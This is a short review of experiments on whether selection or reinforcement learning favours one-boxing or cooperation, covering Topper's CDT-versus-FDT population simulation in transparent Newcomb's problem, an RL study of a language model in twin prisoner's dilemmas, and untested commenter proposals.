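A limited search of preprints and the web found no published experiment that uses an evolution strategy or genetic algorithm to search policy parameters in Newcomb's problem. The closest experiments it found either select between ready-made decision rules or train a language model with a score-function method.

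Topper simulated selection in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the second box if it expects that the agent would take only that box after seeing both full. Half of the 3,000 agents followed causal decision theory and always took both boxes. The other half followed functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a decision rule that the predictor has also modelled. These agents took only the second box whenever that paid more on average.

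With payoffs of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time, the functional agents' expected payoff per round was 9,910, compared with 1,100 for the causal agents. Each agent played 100 rounds per generation. The simulation then copied 1% of the agents, favouring those with high totals, removed 1%, favouring those with low totals, and randomly reassigned the type of 0.1%. Functional agents took over quickly, even when the population began with none.

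Topper then ran six simulations with random payoffs and predictor accuracies, and functional agents took over in three. If the payoff ratio and the predictor's accuracy are uniformly distributed, taking one box pays better in about 61% of cases, so three out of six is unsurprising. In the remaining cases, agents of either type take both boxes, so selection cannot distinguish them.

This supports the prediction that selection on average returns favours one-boxers when the predictor reads each agent. But Topper wrote both decision rules in advance and gave the functional agents the predictor's accuracy, so the simulation doesn't show that a search could discover one-boxing by changing a network's parameters. Albert and Heiner's evolutionary model has the same limitation because it also starts with two given types.

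*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tests a trained network instead, using the running example's payoffs after subtracting 5 and dividing by 5. Training used 32 prompts with 16 responses to each. It scored each response by its average payoff against the other responses to the same prompt, then reinforced those above the group's average. Any response that defected scored at least as well as the group, so the model learned to defect, and training converged after 70 steps. In 1,000 samples, the model was also 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from supporting only evidential decision theory to supporting only causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way.

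The defection follows from the scoring rule, so the shift in stated views is more informative. The training game was deliberately simple, and the post gives no estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

A commenter on the post proposes an evolution strategy that gives both copies of the model the same perturbation, so that each candidate plays against itself. If a candidate cooperates with probability p, its expected return is also p, and the search should move towards cooperation. If the copies had independent perturbations, each candidate would face a different policy, and the search should move towards defection.

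Another suggestion is to add noise to the weights while keeping the usual group-based training. This could favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but only if the noise makes the candidates differ enough. Suppose the training credits actions using the unperturbed weights, and the candidates one-box with an average probability of ½. With the running example's payoffs, training makes one-boxing more likely only if the standard deviation of the candidates' probabilities is above 0.35, so many of them must almost always one-box or almost always two-box. The commenters reported no test of either proposal.
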